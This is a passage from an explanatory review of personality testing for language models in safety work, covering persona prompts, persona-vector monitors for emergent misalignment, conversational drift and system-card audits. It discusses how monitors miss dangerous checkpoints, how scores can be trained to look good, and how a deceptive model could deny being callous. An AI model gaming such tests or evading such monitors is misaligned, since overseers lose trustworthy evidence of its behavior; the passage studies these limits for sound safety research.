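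Later theories made variation part of personality. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* describes one of them, whole trait theory, in which a trait is a distribution of momentary states. A fairly extraverted person is sometimes quiet, but less often than an introvert. People also differ in which situations bring out a trait. For example, two people may both average 3.5 for talkativeness on a scale from 1 to 5, but Ana scores 5 at parties and 2 in meetings, while Ben scores 2 at parties and 5 in meetings. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, reports that such differences are very large for many characteristics, including the Big Five.

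A model can have a personality even if its behavior varies, because the variation may follow a stable pattern. For example, a model could be reliably warm with distressed users and blunt when reviewing code, and this pattern could distinguish it from other models. A persona prompt may also make different models behave alike, as a red traffic light makes both cautious and daring drivers stop. Similar behavior under the prompt wouldn't show that the models behave alike without it.

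The parallel has limits, though. People have reason to behave differently at a party than in a meeting, but reversing the order of a test's answer options is no reason to answer differently. When such a change moves a model's score, the likely cause is a fault in the measurement rather than a flexible personality. Fleeson's defense of traits also depends on evidence that they predict people's behavior over time. Researchers have little such evidence for models' trait scores, although raters do notice consistent differences in how models write.

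Averaging behavior is also harder to justify for a model. A person's daily life supplies the situations to average over, and it is clear whose behavior to average. With a model, researchers have to choose the prompts and decide whether responses given while playing a villain, in long conversations or in other languages belong in the same average. Two careful teams could choose differently and attribute different personalities to the same model.

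## Uses in safety assessment and monitoring of character

A safety team can use a test score without deciding whether a model has a personality, but it has to know which decision the score is meant to support. There are at least four such uses, and they need different evidence:

| Use | What researchers have to show |
|---|---|
| Screening a model before release | Models with better scores behave better in deployment |
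| Noticing a change between versions or during a conversation | The score stays the same while the model does, and moves when its behavior changes |
| Checking training data | Models trained on flagged data change more than models trained on other data |
| Predicting the effect of a persona chosen by a customer | Behavior under that persona changes as predicted in the customer's own tasks |

Screening is the most demanding use because the score has to be meaningful on its own. To detect a change, researchers only need to compare two scores from the same model, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

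### Personas chosen by customers

Companies that build products on a language model often give it a character in the system prompt, a standing instruction that users don't see. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested how such a character affects a model's results on standard benchmarks. They used GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and two sizes of Llama 3. For each Big Five trait, they told the models to be high, medium or low, using the 104 adjectives from Serapio-García's team and adding "extremely" for the high and low levels.

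Conscientiousness had the largest effects. The table gives averages over several wordings of the prompt, with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

| Benchmark | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common false beliefs) | 79.9% | 66.5% | 2.10 |
| ETHICS (commonsense moral judgments) | 69.2% | 54.9% | 2.29 |
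| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.2% | 82.2% | 0.95 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge of biology) | 84.9% | 82.3% | 1.22 |
| Sycophancy (giving up an answer when challenged) | 29.3% | 76.1% | −2.14 |

Psychologists usually call a *d* above 0.8 large, but that convention comes from differences between people. Here the scores vary so little that a gap of 2.6 percentage points on the biology questions produces a *d* of 1.22. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effects. Its text gives a *d* of 1.78 for MMLU and reports that low conscientiousness reduced three models' scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 points, which is more than most of the gaps in the table.

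High extraversion also lowered TruthfulQA scores, by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1 and 9.4 points for a Llama 3 model. A combination of low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered GPT-4.1's score on commonsense morality by 26.4 points but lowered its MMLU score by less than 3 points. Fitz and colleagues conclude that personality affects safety largely independently of ability.

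A simpler explanation is that the models followed instructions. The description of low agreeableness includes "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest", so a model that gives immoral answers is doing what the prompt asks. The exact wording may also matter more than the trait, since low conscientiousness alone caused what the paper calls substantial drops on MMLU, while the combination that includes it caused hardly any. A lower score on WMDP means that the model revealed less dangerous knowledge, so it is not clearly a loss of safety.

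The study is good evidence that a system prompt can change safety results, and Fitz and colleagues sensibly recommend repeating safety tests with adversarial personas. It is less useful to a customer for predicting what a particular persona will do, because all the benchmarks use short questions. Han and colleagues also found that telling models to be agreeable changed their self-reports far more than their sycophancy. A customer who wants a cheerful sales assistant needs its prompt tested in sales conversations, including for whether the assistant misleads buyers.

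### Changes between versions

A questionnaire can help detect changes in a model even if nobody knows what it measures. If a model has given stable answers for months and then answers differently, something has probably changed. Stable answers are much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a model's behavior can change while its self-description stays the same.

Kaplan rejects self-description as a way to detect drift, because the parameters that have changed also produce the self-description. This goes too far, since some fine-tuned models do describe themselves differently, and a changed score can therefore warn of drift. But Kaplan's argument is a good reason not to rely on an unchanged score. Kaplan instead presents the model with situations, such as a chance to expand its own access, and has another model judge the answers. In addition to the null test, researchers train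 copies of a model on increasing shares of harmful advice to learn how small a change the test can detect.

Reasoning can also hide a lot of drift. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B changed visibly only when 90% of the medical advice in its training was harmful, although measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as that share increased. A single overall score would also have missed the drift, because it was concentrated in self-interested behavior and compliance with harmful requests. A broad personality profile could miss a dangerous change for the same reason.

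### Tracking drift with persona vectors

Persona vectors, the directions in a model's internal activity that represent traits, have uses beyond steering. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes how Chen, Arditi and colleagues used them to monitor a model's traits during use, predict how fine-tuning would shift those traits, and flag training data likely to cause an unwanted shift. These uses require access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

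Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured how accurate such monitoring can be. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved checkpoints, copies of the model at successive points in training. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, for example by recommending harmful actions. Their monitor used seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence. They calibrated it on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others:

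| Basis for the warning | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven directions, flexible statistical method | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven directions, linear method | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| One "evil" persona vector, linear method | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss, the usual measure of progress in training | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven directions did much better than the single vector, but only with the flexible method. With the linear method, they missed more of the dangerous checkpoints and gave slightly fewer false alarms, so part of the improvement comes from the choice of statistical method.

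The choice of traits mattered more. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven directions with ones for verbosity, formality, technicality, humor, concreteness, warmth and creativity, the flexible method missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 43.9% for seven random directions. These style traits, which are much of what people call a model's personality, were hardly better than random directions at detecting this kind of danger.

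False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where dangerous checkpoints would be rarer than in the test, which had 217 among 468. If only 100 of 10,000 checkpoints were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the best monitor would catch 98 of them and raise 198 false alarms, so one alarm in three would be real. The single persona vector would catch 96 and raise about 2,525 false alarms, so fewer than one in 25 would be real. Either could still help decide when to run a more expensive behavioral test, which is how Nghiem and colleagues propose to use their monitor.

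The monitor gives little advance warning. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the change in behavior in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The monitor also transfers unreliably. The flexible method missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without recalibration to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make it reliable for them.

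### Drift during a conversation

A model's character can also change during a conversation, without any training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that models drifted away from their usual assistant character when they talked with distressed users or had philosophical discussions about AI, but drifted very little when they helped with code or writing.

To test whether this matters for safety, the researchers had models play one of 275 roles in the first turn and then made a harmful request. The further a model had moved from the assistant character, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations of .39 to .52. Distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. A monitor that measures this distance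 can detect that a model has left its usual character, but not whether the new character is dangerous.

The model's position depended mostly on the latest user message and less on its previous position. Researchers who want to know whether a long conversation itself causes drift therefore need a control. *ContextEcho* (2026) compares a model's answers after a long coding session with its answers after filler text. It also checks whether the model still follows a simple output format, which a program can verify without a model judge.

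### Checking training data

Developers want to find harmful data before they train on it, but a model's behavior alone may not reveal it. Kaplan describes CANARY, a method that looks for harmful fine-tuning data through changes in a model's internal states. According to the method's developer, a model's answers still look normal when less than 7.5% of the data is harmful.

A useful check has to distinguish harmful data from data that merely changes the model. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with questions about extreme sports, training each model once on dangerous answers and once on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless answers moved the internal readings 72% as far as the dangerous ones did. The pattern of movement across the seven directions was therefore a much better indicator of harmful data than its size. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and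 gave false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

These results come from models already in training, so they support a trial run on a small sample of the data more than a filter that judges each example in advance. To validate such a filter, researchers would have to train one model with the flagged examples and another without them, then compare how the two behave. The monitor needs harmful data in its calibration set. It missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers removed every dataset that had made all four models dangerous.

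### What system cards report

Anthropic's system cards include measures of character based on observed behavior. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 simulated sessions in which an investigator model tested the new model. A judge model then scored the sessions on several dozen dimensions. Ten of these concern character, including warmth, support for users' autonomy, condescension, and "character drift", the loss of desirable traits in very long interactions. Mythos 5.1 was less warm and less fun than Mythos 5, and more inclined to discourage or moralize. Another Anthropic system card also lists character traits under its behavioral audit.

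The September card's table of contents lists no personality inventory. The card does include self-reports from interviews about the model's welfare. In those interviews, Mythos 5.1 most often raised the concern that its own reports might not be valid, because training may have taught it to answer positively. Another audit score checks how well a model's descriptions of itself match its behavior. By contrast, *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* uses self-ratings to produce "character cards" for 22 models, which list each model's dominant traits and most similar fictional characters.

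An audit comes closer to measuring what a safety team needs to know, but it also has weaknesses. Anthropic warns that its scenarios differ from real use, that most are in English, and that they have limited coverage of very long interactions. Character drift should appear in those long interactions. The scores depend on the choice of scenarios, so they are mainly useful for comparing models. The judge was Mythos 5, a close relative of the model under test, and the two could share a standard for what counts as warm or admirable.

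### Validated tests and false assurance

Serapio-García's team wants regulation to make AI systems more transparent and prevent misuse. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the researchers worry that a chatbot with a carefully shaped personality could be more persuasive and manipulate people. Validated tests would help regulators, who need a way to measure a trait before they can enforce a limit on it.

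An official test that doesn't predict behavior could be worse than none, because it would certify dangerous models as safe. Serapio-García acknowledges that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable "but behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks". Requiring a particular score would also give developers a reason to train for it. Lulla and colleagues changed Short Dark Triad scores with as few as 36 training items from other questionnaires, and a developer could presumably lower the scores in the same way. Serapio-García's team mostly validated its test on characters assigned by prompt, so the results better support using it to check whether a persona prompt had its intended effect than using it to regulate a model's default character.

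### A low psychopathy score as evidence about deception

In the study by Fitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1 without an assigned personality scored 1.33 out of 5 on the psychopathy scale of the Short Dark Triad. Before a developer could treat such a score as evidence that a model won't deceive people in deployment, researchers would have to show several things:

- **The score reflects the content of the items.** It should stay low when researchers reword the items, change the answer format and balance the scoring directions.
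- **The model isn't just rejecting statements that sound bad.** Less obvious items, or choices between equally flattering statements, should give the same result.
- **The scale measures psychopathy in models.** Its items should go together across many models without assigned characters.
- **Psychopathy is the relevant trait.** The scale is about callousness and impulsiveness, but a patient, polite model can deceive people too. GPT-4.1 scored 2.56 on Machiavellianism, which is closer to the subject.
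- **Low scorers deceive less.** Researchers would have to measure deception in separate conversations, across many models, and in tasks where lying helps the model succeed.
- **The result holds in deployment.** That includes customers' system prompts, long tasks with tools, different reasoning settings, and situations the model doesn't recognize as tests.

A model can score higher on a psychopathy questionnaire and also answer more truthfully. When a prompt told GPT-4.1 to be neither high nor low on any Big Five trait, its psychopathy score rose from 1.33 to 2.78, which suggested a much worse character, but its TruthfulQA score improved by 3.9 points.

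Even a stable score is useful only if deceptive models score differently from honest ones. Suppose 10% of models are deceptive, 95% of honest models score low on psychopathy, and 90% of deceptive ones do too, since a deceptive model has every reason to deny being callous. The chance that a low-scoring model is deceptive is then:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9.5%

The test has reduced the estimated risk from 10% to 9.5%. Researchers would have to measure deception directly in many models to find out whether the real figures are better than this. For any model tested that way, the direct measurement would be better evidence than the questionnaire.
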